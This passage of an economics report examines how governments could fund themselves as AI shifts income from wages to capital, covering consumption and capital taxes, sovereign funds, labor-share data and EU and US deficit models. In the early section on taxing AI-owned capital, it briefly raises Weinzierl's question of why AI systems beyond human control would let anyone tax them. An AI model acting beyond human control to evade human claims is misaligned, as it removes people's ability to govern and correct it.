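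The 4 percent result depends heavily on the logarithm. With that assumption, the result is the same however productive the capital is and however much the AI system values its own future. Korinek and Lockwood also report a case they consider more realistic, in which people are less willing to shift consumption between years. In that case, if capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 percent. That rate would take about 63 percent of the gain in the example above (also calculated for this reference). The argument for harvesting still holds, but 4 percent is a poor guide to an actual tax rate.

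The discount rate is also partly an ethical choice. A government that cared more about future generations might use a rate of 1 percent. With the model's logarithmic preferences, people would at first receive a quarter of what they would get from a 4 percent tax, and it would take about 45 years before they received more (calculated for this reference). Most of today's adults would probably be worse off.

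Weinzierl raises a more basic problem by asking why AI systems beyond human control would allow anyone to tax them. The model assumes that they pay. If humans are still in charge, he is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood about taxing capital. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, and somewhat slower investment would be a minor concern in a very rich economy. He adds that taxes on capital owners can help people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that standard models leave out.

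The harvesting rule may be more useful for AI that a government or nonprofit operates for human benefit, because no one has to force an unwilling owner to pay. Under the same assumptions, the operator distributes 4 percent of the resources each year and reinvests the rest.

### Owning a share of the machines

A government can also get income from capital by owning it. A sovereign wealth fund is a public investment fund, and one that held shares in AI companies would receive dividends. Private investors would keep the full return on their own shares, so the fund would not discourage them from investing. The fund would also insure the government against losing wage tax revenue, since its shares would probably gain value if AI replaced a large fraction of workers. If AI disappoints, wage taxes would still bring in money.

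To replace current US tax revenue, a government investment fund earning 5 percent a year would need assets worth five times annual GDP (calculated for this reference). A fund that starts small could still pay for part of a basic income, and its payout would give the government a policy tool that doesn't depend on anyone having a job. But the government has to buy the shares first, and if investors already expect AI to succeed, the price will reflect that.

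Windfall clauses and universal basic capital are alternatives to a public fund. A windfall clause is an AI company's voluntary promise to share its gains widely if they become exceptionally large. It costs the government nothing, but it is a weak basis for a public budget because companies may choose not to make the promise. Universal basic capital gives each person a stake in AI companies or a right to part of the income from capital. Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell these stakes, because ownership could otherwise become concentrated again.

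They think a stake has an advantage over a basic income because its value grows automatically with the capital stock, whereas politicians would have to keep raising a basic income, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby against the increases. How much existing owners lose depends on how citizens get their stakes. A government that buys shares at market prices takes nothing from the owners. One plan that Growiec and colleagues describe would require large firms to transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which is close to a tax on existing wealth.

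Weinzierl doubts that a large basic income would be enough to help societies adjust to the loss of jobs. He suggests subsidizing work, including activities that pay little today but give people a sense of purpose. Korinek and Lockwood would tie payments to work only if work had benefits that people overlook when deciding for themselves, such as social contact or political stability. Otherwise, they argue, people are better off choosing freely. Neither side has direct evidence, because no country has introduced a permanent universal basic income.

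### Three other answers from 2026

Growiec and colleagues rank the options differently. In their model, production needs both physical capital, such as computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, software becomes plentiful, physical capital limits output, and nearly all income goes to the owners of that capital. Growiec and colleagues conclude that universal basic capital, or a basic income financed by capital taxes, would reduce inequality most reliably. A consumption tax would help less, and a token tax would eventually do almost nothing, because software would earn hardly any income.

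The studies disagree partly because they ask different questions. Growiec and colleagues compare how much each policy reduces inequality but don't model how taxes change saving and investment, and those effects are the main reason Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes. The verdict on token taxes also seems too harsh. A token's price covers the chips that produce it as well as the software, so a percentage tax on that price would still reach some of the income from hardware.

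The same three economists have also made a case for taxing AI sooner. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), the tax becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones, which the economists think could happen soon. Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, reach conclusions closer to Korinek and Lockwood's. In their model of the US economy, where automation displaces unskilled workers, the best policy is a small tax on capital income and, in the main case, no robot tax.

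In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) would keep taxing labor, but mainly the labor of people who build AI. In their model, these workers' wages rise faster than GDP, while the wages of workers who compete with AI fall. Taxing the first group can compensate the second without reducing output, because everyone in the model works the same hours whatever the tax. Taxes on AI products would distort production.

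The necessary tax rate depends on the goal. In a simple version of the model, equal numbers of AI builders and replaceable workers start on equal pay. If AI becomes four times as productive, the builders' wages double and the others' wages halve. A 25 percent tax on the builders, transferred to the other workers, brings them back to their old pay. At sixteen times the original productivity, 19 percent is enough because the builders earn so much more. Keeping the two groups' incomes equal would require about 38 percent in the first case and 47 percent in the second (calculated for this reference from the model's equations).

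If a monopoly produces AI, a tax on its profits cannot compensate the losers at first, but it can once the profits have grown. This is useful advice for a period in which AI engineers earn very high salaries, but it doesn't answer Korinek and Lockwood's question, because the model contains no capital. Without a monopoly, all income in the model goes to workers, so the base for labor taxes can never disappear.

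### Evasion, old wealth and concentrated ownership

A higher consumption tax makes evasion more profitable because a buyer and seller save more by hiding a sale. Korinek and Lockwood accept that this limits the rate. Governments could improve enforcement and tax digital services, which are easy to monitor, more heavily than goods that are easy to sell on the black market. If consumption taxes still fall short, the model implies that some tax on the normal return to capital is justified, even though it harms investment.

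People and companies can also avoid capital taxes. *Do tech billionaires dream of shared abundance* (2026), an essay from the University of Technology Sydney, cites the economist Gabriel Zucman's figures for France. Working-class people there pay an effective tax rate of around 45 percent and the middle classes around 50 percent, but the ultra-rich pay 13 percent because so little of their wealth shows up as taxable income. Companies can also move profits to low-tax countries. A tax on capital therefore needs more international cooperation than a tax on what people buy at home.

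The second objection concerns taxing wealth that people have already accumulated. In theory, a surprise one-time tax on this wealth is efficient, because nobody can undo past saving to avoid it. But the government will have the same reason to tax wealth again next year, and investors who expect this will save less or move their money. Korinek and Lockwood therefore rule out an explicit wealth levy as impractical, partly because it would look like expropriation.

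Their consumption tax has a similar effect, though. If a government suddenly introduces a 25 percent consumption tax, existing savings buy 20 percent less. Retirees who already paid income tax on the wages they saved would pay again when they spent the money. Phasing the tax in avoids the surprise but makes waiting to spend steadily more expensive. If the rate rises from 10 to 37.5 percent over 20 years, the effect on someone whose savings earn 5 percent a year is like a tax of about 23 percent on the return (calculated for this reference). The claim that consumption taxes don't discourage saving assumes a constant rate, which a country would not have during the transition.

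In the model's most extreme case, a consumption tax is almost the same as expropriation. Suppose one person can afford to consume 10 dollars before tax and another 190, and the government shares the revenue equally. With a consumption tax of 100 percent, they end up with 55 and 145 dollars. At 900 percent, they end up with 91 and 109 (calculated for this report). The owners keep their shares but can buy little more than anyone else, so they would probably resist this as strongly as an open wealth tax.

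Concentrated ownership is the hardest objection to answer, because very rich people spend so little of what they own. If someone with 10 billion dollars buys 20 million dollars' worth of goods a year, a 37.5 percent consumption tax collects 7.5 million dollars, or 0.075 percent of the fortune. A 2 percent annual wealth tax would collect 200 million dollars (calculated for this reference). In 2025, France debated a 2 percent minimum tax on fortunes of at least 100 million euros. The proposal infuriated Bernard Arnault, the country's richest man, according to Prospect's *Gabriel Zucman* (2026).

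Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to make such concentration extreme, partly because ordinary savers cannot invest in many of the most promising private companies. They see a global and highly progressive tax on capital or its income as essentially the only remedy, unless the rich become far more generous. Korinek and Lockwood suggest a progressive consumption tax, which would apply higher rates to people who spend more but would not tax shares that their owners never sell.

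They would reply that owners or their heirs will pay the tax later, when they spend the wealth. This works if wealth matters only for what it can buy. But a large shareholder can influence companies and politicians without consuming anything, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about that influence. A consumption tax could therefore pay for schools and a generous basic income while leaving control of the economy with a few owners.

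## The view that labor will remain central to production

ITIF doubts that governments will face anything like the scenario Korinek and Lockwood plan for, in which machines can do essentially all valuable work. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (May 2026), it predicts that most displaced workers will move to new occupations and industries, as workers did after the arrival of industrial machinery, computers and the internet. It advises governments to spread AI widely and help workers retrain.

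ITIF relies almost entirely on the historical record to argue that AI will resemble earlier technologies. Economists have given better reasons why people might keep a large share of income even as machines improve.

### New tasks for people

Acemoglu and Restrepo, who developed the task model described earlier, point out that technology also creates work, such as repairing computers and typing data into spreadsheets. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes their argument that new tasks restore demand for labor if people have a comparative advantage in them.

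Suppose firms spend the same amount on each of 100 tasks and people do 60 of them, so the labor share is 60 percent. Machines then take over 12 of the human tasks, and the share drops to 48 percent. If 12 new human tasks replace 12 machine tasks, the share returns to 60 percent. But if the new tasks are added to the existing 100, people do 60 tasks out of 112, or 54 percent. Returning the share to 60 percent this way would take 30 new human tasks (calculated for this report).

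People must also be cheaper than machines for the new work. They usually were in the past, because a machine built for one task, such as weaving, couldn't learn a new one, such as repairing looms. An AI system that learns new tasks as fast as people do, which no earlier machine could, could take over the new work along with the old.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

The bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti call weak links could protect workers even if no new tasks are created. In their model, every task is essential and people improve only slowly at the tasks they still do, so those tasks increasingly limit how much the economy can produce.

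How much this protects workers depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which firms shift from one task toward another when their relative price changes by 1 percent. At σ = 1, firms spend the same share on each task whatever it costs, as in the simple model used earlier. Below 1, a task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP and machines become infinitely good at all of them, output grows by a factor of

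(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so infinitely productive programming would raise output by only 0.9 percent (calculated for this reference). If cognitive work worth a third of GDP became infinitely productive, output would rise by a little under a fifth. At σ = 0.75, however, the same change in cognitive work would more than triple output, so the result depends heavily on σ, which economists can only estimate.

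The history of computers supports a low σ. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 percent in the dot-com era to 3.0 percent. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if firms had stopped automating additional tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, capital's share of income would have fallen to practically zero instead of reaching 42 percent. In this model, better machines by themselves raise labor's share, and capital's share rises only when machines take over additional tasks.

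These estimates are shaky. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If automation actually proceeded at half the measured pace, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### What happens when machines learn the last task

An example shows how much depends on whether any essential task still requires people. An economy has 100 equally important tasks, and σ is 0.5. Machines do 40 of the tasks, people do 60, and output is worth 100 dollars. One unit of machine capacity does as much as one unit of labor on any task that both can do. Machine capacity then grows tenfold or a hundredfold, while the number of workers stays the same. The figures were calculated for this report.

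| Tasks machines can do | Machine capacity | Output (dollars) | Total pay (dollars) | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Starting level | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 40 | 10 times | 156 | 146 | 94% |
| 68 | 10 times | 349 | 208 | 60% |
| 100 | 10 times | 460 | 60 | 13% |
| 100 | 100 times | 4,060 | 60 | 1.5% |

If machines can't take on any new tasks, workers receive nearly all the income because the 60 tasks only they can do limit production. If machines can do 28 more tasks, the labor share stays at 60 percent and pay more than triples. But once machines can do every task, pay drops back to 60 dollars, because no firm will pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Adding machines then raises output but not pay. Rising wages during the transition would therefore be poor evidence that pay will stay high.

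Workers are also less protected if firms can easily substitute cheap tasks for expensive ones. With σ at 2, multiplying machine capacity by ten would cut the labor share to 32 percent even if machines could still do only 40 tasks, although total pay would still rise to 112 dollars (also calculated for this reference).

Jones and Tonetti get the same range of outcomes when they simulate the future. Capital's share eventually falls to zero if people always do 3 percent of tasks, and rises to 100 percent if machines eventually do every task. It stays near 37 percent in an intermediate case, where the fraction of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If AI continues the historical pattern of the private economy, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and growth in the three cases doesn't visibly differ for about 75 years. If the whole economy instead automates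 like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people still do some essential tasks, which means the model is no longer useful by that point.

Jones and Tonetti therefore give a reason to expect a slow transition, but no guarantee that labor will stay central. Their data on past automation end in 2023, before AI could do much of what it does now. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that growth can accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to this idea of bottlenecks. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a model by Davidson and coauthors in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks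 if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. How fast machines will learn the remaining tasks depends mostly on AI, and can't be determined from the economic record since 1950.

### Teams of people, and services people want from people

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some kinds of work for several decades, including running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Professional sports, another of their examples, are different because spectators want to watch people, even if a robot could run faster. Customers might feel the same about some teachers, nurses or musicians.

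Such preferences could keep the labor share above some minimum. Suppose households spend 30 percent of their budgets on services that must come from people, and two thirds of the price goes to workers. Labor then receives 20 percent of household spending. If households buy two thirds of everything the economy produces, the labor share is at least 13 percent. If so much output is reinvested that households buy only one third, the minimum falls to 7 percent (calculated for this reference). Nobody knows how much extra people would pay for a human teacher if a machine taught better for almost nothing.

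*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) accepts that regulation and a preference for human-made goods could leave large parts of the economy to people, but argues that output could still grow enormously before those parts limited growth. Labor could therefore keep a modest share of a much larger economy, which would be comfortable for workers but would do little for a government that relies on taxing wages.

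People might also keep work because they complement one another. *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), gives the example of coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. A firm needs both skills and its weaker skill holds it back, so either kind of worker alone rates only 1.8 overall, while a balanced team rates 5. An AI system that scored 3 at both skills (scores chosen for this reference) would rate 3 overall, above any of these people alone but below the team. Tests that compare AI with one person at a time can therefore exaggerate how easily it would replace a company's staff. The team's advantage disappears once AI beats the best people at every skill and its copies can work together at least as well as people do.

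### Why measures of the labor share differ

Existing data can show whether the labor share is already falling, but its level depends heavily on the definition. In the 2019 figures that Karabarbounis presents, US employee compensation was 11.4 trillion dollars, or 53 percent of GDP. But GDP includes sales and property taxes, as well as the income of the self-employed, which mixes pay with profit. One of his preferred measures excludes both from the total, which is equivalent to dividing them between labor and capital in the same proportion as other income. This gives a labor share of 62 percent. Also subtracting depreciation, the loss of value as buildings, machines and software age, raises it to 76 percent (percentages calculated for this reference).

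Depreciation also affects the trend, because businesses now own more software and computers, which lose value quickly, and so more of their gross income goes toward replacing them. This lowers the gross labor share even if workers and owners divide the rest as before. Karabarbounis still prefers the gross measure for studying production, because replacing equipment uses up real output and statisticians can only estimate depreciation. The net measure, which subtracts depreciation, may be a better guide to taxable income, since companies can usually deduct it.

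### The American decline and its older causes

The official US series for the labor share begins in 1947. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a speech that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after World War II and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). That is roughly right, although *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the peak at 66.2 percent in late 1960. The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent. It reached 52.7 percent, the lowest on record, in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

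According to ITIF, the labor share stayed largely between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023 and fell by only 0.1 percent a year on average. The official measure has fallen by about 0.4 percentage points a year since early 2000 (calculated for this reference). ITIF may define the labor share differently, but most of the decline is recent, which a 73-year average doesn't show.

International Business Times reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employee compensation makes up less than half of gross domestic income. Hourly pay still rose by 0.7 percent after inflation over the year, but output per hour rose by 2.4 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows corporate profits rising by 206 billion dollars in the third quarter, after rising by 384 billion in the second.

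In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein, a former adviser to President Biden, gives the percentage change in the labor share as pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. With the figures above, the share falls by about 1.7 percent, or 0.9 percentage points, in a year (calculated for this reference). This is approximate because consumer prices and the prices of what businesses produce don't rise at exactly the same rate. Bernstein finds it unusual that the share is falling while unemployment is low. Before 2000, low unemployment usually helped workers win a larger share.

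Karabarbounis, whose data end in 2022, reports that labor's share of income has also fallen in most European countries, and by about 6 percentage points worldwide since 1980. International accounts separate out the income of the self-employed less clearly than American ones do, so he considers the corporate sector a good basis for comparing countries. The official American labor share doesn't cover the whole economy, so comparing it with a wage share for an entire European economy would be misleading.

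Most of the decline in labor's share of American income happened before generative AI. Of the 11 points lost since early 2000, 7 to 10 had been lost by the time the share settled into its 2010s range (calculated for this reference). Bernstein cites an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the decline reflects how business owners report their income. Changes in tax law encouraged owners, especially in professional services, finance and health care, to choose legal forms that let them take pay for their own work as profit.

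To explain the rest of the decline in the labor share, Karabarbounis considers changes in product markets, labor markets, capital markets and globalization. He thinks the most plausible causes are technological, including computers and earlier automation, though he notes that this isn't necessarily the dominant view among economists. If he is right, automation has been reducing the labor share for decades without causing mass unemployment, which would support ITIF's view on jobs but not its view on the labor share.

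### What employment data can and cannot rule out

There is no sign yet of a general collapse in employment. Total hours worked in US nonfarm businesses rose by 0.2 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output rose by 2.6 percent. Since late 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year, about the same as the average since 1947. In the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly figures are too volatile to show a new trend.

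Most studies of generative AI's effect on employment compare more and less exposed occupations and find no clear difference. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) asked how large an effect such studies could have missed. From late 2024 to mid-2026, employed American adults used generative AI for between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their work hours and reported saving between 1.4 and 2.2 percent. Meng and Chen calculated how much employment would fall if employers used all of the saved time to cut jobs, and checked whether the data rule out a drop that large.

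The data don't rule out that all the time saved by AI is converted into job losses. In a version of a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research group at Yale, full conversion corresponds to an employment response of 0.36 per unit of AI time, and the upper limit consistent with the data is 0.39. If people in one occupation use AI for 10 percentage points more of their working time than people in another, full conversion would reduce employment in the first occupation by about 3.5 percent relative to the second, and the upper limit is a fall of 3.8 percent (calculated for this reference). In a second comparison, full conversion corresponds to 0.35 and the upper limit is 0.45.

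Meng and Chen's calculation shows that a finding of "no clear effect" is weak evidence of no effect when people use AI for only about one hour in twenty. It doesn't show that anybody lost a job. They assume that an occupation's AI use is proportional to its measured exposure and that employment responds equally strongly everywhere, and they made some choices after seeing the results.

Slower employment growth in occupations exposed to AI also doesn't prove that AI is reducing the need for workers. Across 686 occupations, Meng and Chen found that those with more AI exposure had slower employment growth between May 2022 and May 2025. But their estimate for 2016 to 2019, before generative AI, was also negative and more than half as large. When they compared only occupations within the same broad group, the recent difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

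The best evidence of displacement concerns young workers. Meng and Chen cite an August 2026 revision of a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which finds a 19 percent employment gap for people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Tucker finds a 12.4 percent decline for people aged 22 to 24 and attributes up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Other research finds that firms have slowed junior hiring, which would hurt people looking for a first job without causing layoffs.

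AI probably explains some, but not all, of the difficulty young people have in finding work, and the evidence doesn't show how much. The gap in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues shrinks after they account for education, and some of it predates generative AI. Young workers in exposed occupations suffered similar relative declines around the 2001 and 2008 recessions. In Denmark, the decline isn't concentrated in workplaces that encourage employees to use AI. One study finds a positive association between AI and entry-level hiring.

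Average pay could also be misleading. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that average pay in the remaining jobs can rise while total labor income falls. If 100 workers earn 1,000 dollars each and automation leaves 40 who earn 1,500 each, average pay rises by half but total pay falls from 100,000 to 60,000 dollars (calculated for this reference). A government that tracked average wages would think workers were doing well while its tax base shrank.

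Imas and colleagues report no big effects of AI on employment so far, although startups are leaner and demand for experienced managers is steady or rising. They attribute the limited effect partly to AI agents being poor at coordinating. In their model, employment changes gradually while AI replaces individual workers inside companies that also employ people. If AI agents became good enough at coordinating to run large firms with few people, those firms could outcompete human ones and employment could fall suddenly. Stable employment in 2026 is good for today's workers, but it doesn't rule out an abrupt change later.

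## Whether government revenue keeps up when income moves from wages to profits

Automation can reduce government revenue even if nobody loses a job. Bastani and colleagues estimate that taxes and social contributions in the European Union take about 37 percent of employees' pay but only about 20 percent of income from capital. At those rates, governments collect about 17 euros less for every 100 euros of income that moves from wages to profits. Automation also makes the economy larger, which raises revenue. If tax rules don't change, whether revenue keeps up depends on which effect is bigger and on how much public spending grows.

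### How much revenue depends on wages

In the United States, personal income taxes and social contributions brought in 64 percent of all tax revenue in 2023, while corporate income taxes brought in 9 percent. The table compares this with several European countries, using figures from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) for all levels of government. The consumption column combines value-added tax and other taxes on goods and services. Property taxes and smaller taxes make up the rest.

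| 2023 | Tax revenue, % of GDP | Personal income tax, % of revenue | Social contributions, % of revenue | Corporate income tax, % of revenue | Consumption taxes, % of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.6 | 40.0 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 16.6 |
| Germany | 37.3 | 26.4 | 38.4 | 6.0 | 26.7 |
| France | 43.9 | 21.5 | 33.2 | 5.4 | 25.8 |
| Netherlands | 39.3 | 23.3 | 31.3 | 12.7 | 29.2 |
| Slovakia | 35.1 | 10.8 | 42.6 | 10.3 | 34.1 |
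| Ireland | 21.3 | 31.1 | 15.6 | 21.5 | 26.2 |
| OECD average | 33.7 | 23.7 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 31.3 |

The three quarters mentioned earlier covers only the federal government. The American figure here is lower because it also includes states and cities, which rely more on sales and property taxes.

Personal income tax falls on pensions, dividends and self-employment earnings as well as wages. In an OECD (2025) breakdown for 29 countries, employment was the largest source of income tax revenue in every country and supplied at least 60 percent in 24. Capital supplied less than 5 percent in ten countries. In the Netherlands its contribution was negative, because homeowners deduct their mortgage interest. The breakdown counts employees' stock options as employment income, so some of the revenue from rising AI share prices appears as tax on labor.

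Governments have recently come to rely on wages a little more. The OECD (2025) reports that average tax revenue in its member countries reached a record 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024, and that social contributions rose relative to GDP in 26 of 36 countries. Profits are a less steady source of revenue. Between 2023 and 2024, corporate tax revenue fell by 1.1 percent of GDP in Korea and 2.2 percent in Norway. A government that replaced wage taxes with profit taxes would probably need larger reserves, even if both raised the same amount on average.

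### The most a wage tax can raise

A government could respond to a falling labor share by taxing wages more heavily, but only up to a point. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a labor tax can raise as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the capital share, so 1 − α is the labor share. The response of labor supply, ε, is the percentage by which people work more when their after-tax wage rises by 1 percent. The ceiling is below the labor share because people work less when taxes rise. The table, calculated for this reference from the formulas, uses an ε of 0.5.

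| Labor share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, % of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

The revenue-maximizing tax rate on wages rises as labor becomes less important. If everyone works 10 percent less, labor becomes scarcer and hourly wages rise, which makes up for part of the lost pay. Total pay then falls by about 6 percent if labor's share of income is 60 percent, but by only 1 percent if it is 10 percent (also calculated for this reference). The government can therefore set a very high rate without losing much of the tax base, but the base is so small that this raises little extra revenue.

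A wage tax alone could match today's total American tax revenue only if the labor share were at least 29 percent. Matching the OECD average of 34.1 percent of GDP would take a labor share of at least 41 percent (calculated for this reference). Below these levels, governments would still have revenue from other taxes, but a wage tax alone could not fund a state of the present size.

No government would want to be near the ceiling, because at a labor share of 60 percent, the 77 percent tax would make output about 36 percent lower than with no wage tax. The formula also assumes that the capital stock is fixed. If companies invested less as people worked less, until capital had shrunk by the same proportion as labor, the ceiling would be 40 percent of output at a labor share of 60 percent and about 7 percent at a labor share of 10 percent (also calculated for this reference).

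### A European budget under automation

The ceiling applies to a distant future. For a smaller and nearer change, Bastani and colleagues write the government's deficit before interest payments as

b = sE − τL × sL − τK × (1 − sL) − τC × (1 − sE) − x

All amounts are shares of value added, which is roughly GDP before sales taxes. Public services such as schools, hospitals and administration cost sE. The labor share is sL, and the tax rates on labor, capital and private consumption are τL, τK and τC. The last term, x, is all other taxes minus pensions, cash benefits and other spending.

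Based on the EU's figures for 2023, public services cost 18 percent of value added. Labor taxes raise 19 percent, consumption taxes 16 percent and capital taxes 9 percent (calculated for this reference from the model's inputs). Most of the revenue left after paying for services goes to pensions and benefits.

In the benchmark scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. Each newly automated task initially costs 20 percent less. Output grows by 12 percent, wages by 2.8 percent and capital income by 23 percent. The labor share falls by about 4.5 percentage points. Because the tax rate on labor is 17.4 points higher than the rate on capital, this shift reduces government revenue by about 0.8 percent of value added. Revenue from the three taxes still rises by roughly 11 percent (calculated for this reference), slightly less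 than output.

The deficit then depends on how much governments provide in public services. In the main case, they provide as much as households would want at the new incomes and costs, which is 11 percent more. Spending on these services doesn't shrink relative to the economy, so nothing offsets the weaker revenue, and the deficit rises by 0.87 percent of value added. That is about two thirds of the increase in spending on aging that the European Commission projects between 2022 and 2070.

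If governments instead provide the same school places, hospital treatments and hours of care as before, the deficit falls by 1.54 percent of value added. Spending on these services falls by about two percentage points as a share of the larger economy, which more than covers the lost revenue. But private consumption rises by 17 percent in this case, while public services do not grow at all. Between the two extremes, governments could expand services by 7.3 percent without changing the deficit.

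### Why cheaper public services don't solve the problem

Public services also become more expensive relative to other things. A hospital has to pay nurses enough to keep them from leaving for firms that automation has made more productive, even if nursing has changed little. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it in 1967 to explain why city budgets keep growing. In the benchmark scenario, the cost of a unit of public services rises 1.5 percent relative to private goods.

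The cost disease adds less than 0.1 points to the deficit in this model, despite the attention it gets in debates about the welfare state. The model may understate the effect because it assumes that demand for services grows only in proportion to income. American health spending has grown faster than income, and if European voters behave similarly, the extra spending could be much larger.

In the model, automating public services faster makes the deficit slightly worse. The deficit rises by 0.83 percent of value added if only private firms automate, and by 0.92 percent if public services automate just as fast. This happens because the additional automation increases output but not total wages, so all of the extra income goes to capital, which governments tax lightly. People also use the savings to demand more services. Automating public services reduces the deficit only in the Netherlands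 and Luxembourg, and the reduction there is tiny.

If AI makes public employees such as teachers or doctors more productive without taking over their tasks, services get cheaper and no income moves from labor to capital. The deficit then falls whether or not governments expand services. A finance ministry therefore has a reason to prefer AI that helps a doctor reach a diagnosis over AI that replaces the doctor, although the cost of each system would also matter.

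### Why some countries lose more

The same amount of automation raises the deficit by 0.41 percent of value added in Luxembourg and by 1.43 percent in Slovakia. Most of the difference comes from the gap between tax rates on labor and capital. The rate on labor is 29 percentage points higher than the rate on capital in Slovakia, but only about 7 points higher in the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The size of the public sector matters much less. A country could protect its budget by narrowing the gap before automation arrives, for example with some of the replacement taxes that Korinek and Lockwood discuss.

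The ranking is less reliable for countries with many self-employed people. Greece comes second in the main results, in which all income of the self-employed counts as capital income. If two thirds of it counts as labor income instead, Greece drops to 23rd out of 27. In both versions, every country's deficit rises when services keep up with demand and falls when governments freeze them.

Pensions could change the result for all of them. The figures so far assume that pensions and other cash benefits, which cost 17.6 percent of value added, grow as fast as the economy. If benefits grow only as fast as wages, they cost about 1.5 points less after automation, and if they grow only as fast as prices, about 2 points less. Either saving is larger than the 0.87-point increase in the deficit. Governments could balance their budgets this way without passing a new law, but pensioners would fall behind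 everyone who owns capital.

The model leaves out unemployment, which would reduce tax revenue and increase spending on benefits. If the stock of machines is fixed, so that wages fall by 9 to 10 percent instead of rising, the deficit increases by only 0.47 percent of value added when services follow demand. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size.

### What faster growth does to American debt

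The Congressional Budget Office expects US federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) use scenarios to estimate how faster productivity growth from AI would change the debt projection if Congress didn't change the tax rules. They don't say how likely each scenario is.

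| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Change in debt after 30 years, in points of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains in proportion to income | 0.5 points | −39 |
| Only the richest fifth gains | 0.5 points | −49 |
| Only the richest fifth gains, and 2 percent of workers lose their jobs | 0.5 points | about −49 |
| Only capital owners in the richest fifth gain, and 6 percent of workers lose their jobs | 1 point | −49 |

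These figures look much better than the European ones, but very little of the improvement comes from taxes. When everyone gains, revenue accounts for 2 of the 39 points. Growth pushes some people into higher tax brackets, but after three decades this raises revenue by only 0.14 percent of GDP. Another 7 points come from existing debt, which shrinks relative to a larger economy even with higher interest rates. The remaining 30 points come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP.

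Some of that slow growth is already in the law. Social Security, the public pension system, links a new retiree's first benefit to wages, but afterward the benefit rises only with prices. A retiree therefore falls further behind workers every year, and faster growth widens the gap. Other savings depend on Dynan and colleagues' assumption that spending Congress decides each year, such as defense, education and research, rises only with inflation for the first ten years. This spending was 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 and would fall to 4.5 percent by 2056.

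Congress has not behaved like this in the past. Defense spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and other spending that Congress sets each year has shown none for six. Dynan and colleagues therefore call the improvement at least partly illusory. As in the European case with frozen services, growth helps the budget mainly because the government becomes smaller relative to the economy. Even with the full 39-point improvement, debt would rise to 136 percent of GDP (calculated for this reference).

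Greater inequality reduces the debt further because the richest fifth of households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The government therefore collects more when the richest fifth receive all the gains from AI. Its finances can be healthy even if the other four fifths get no extra income from AI.

### When all the gains go to capital

The last scenario has twice as much additional productivity growth, which raises GDP after 30 years by 35 percent instead of 16 percent. Yet it reduces debt by 49 points of GDP, the same as in the scenario with half the additional growth, where the gains go to both the labor and the capital of the richest fifth. This is because the new capital income is taxed at a lower rate, which Dynan and colleagues put at about 15 percent. If the richest fifth received the same gains as a mixture of wages and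 capital income, debt would fall by 94 points, to below its current level. The shift to capital therefore leaves debt 45 points of GDP higher after 30 years (calculated for this reference).

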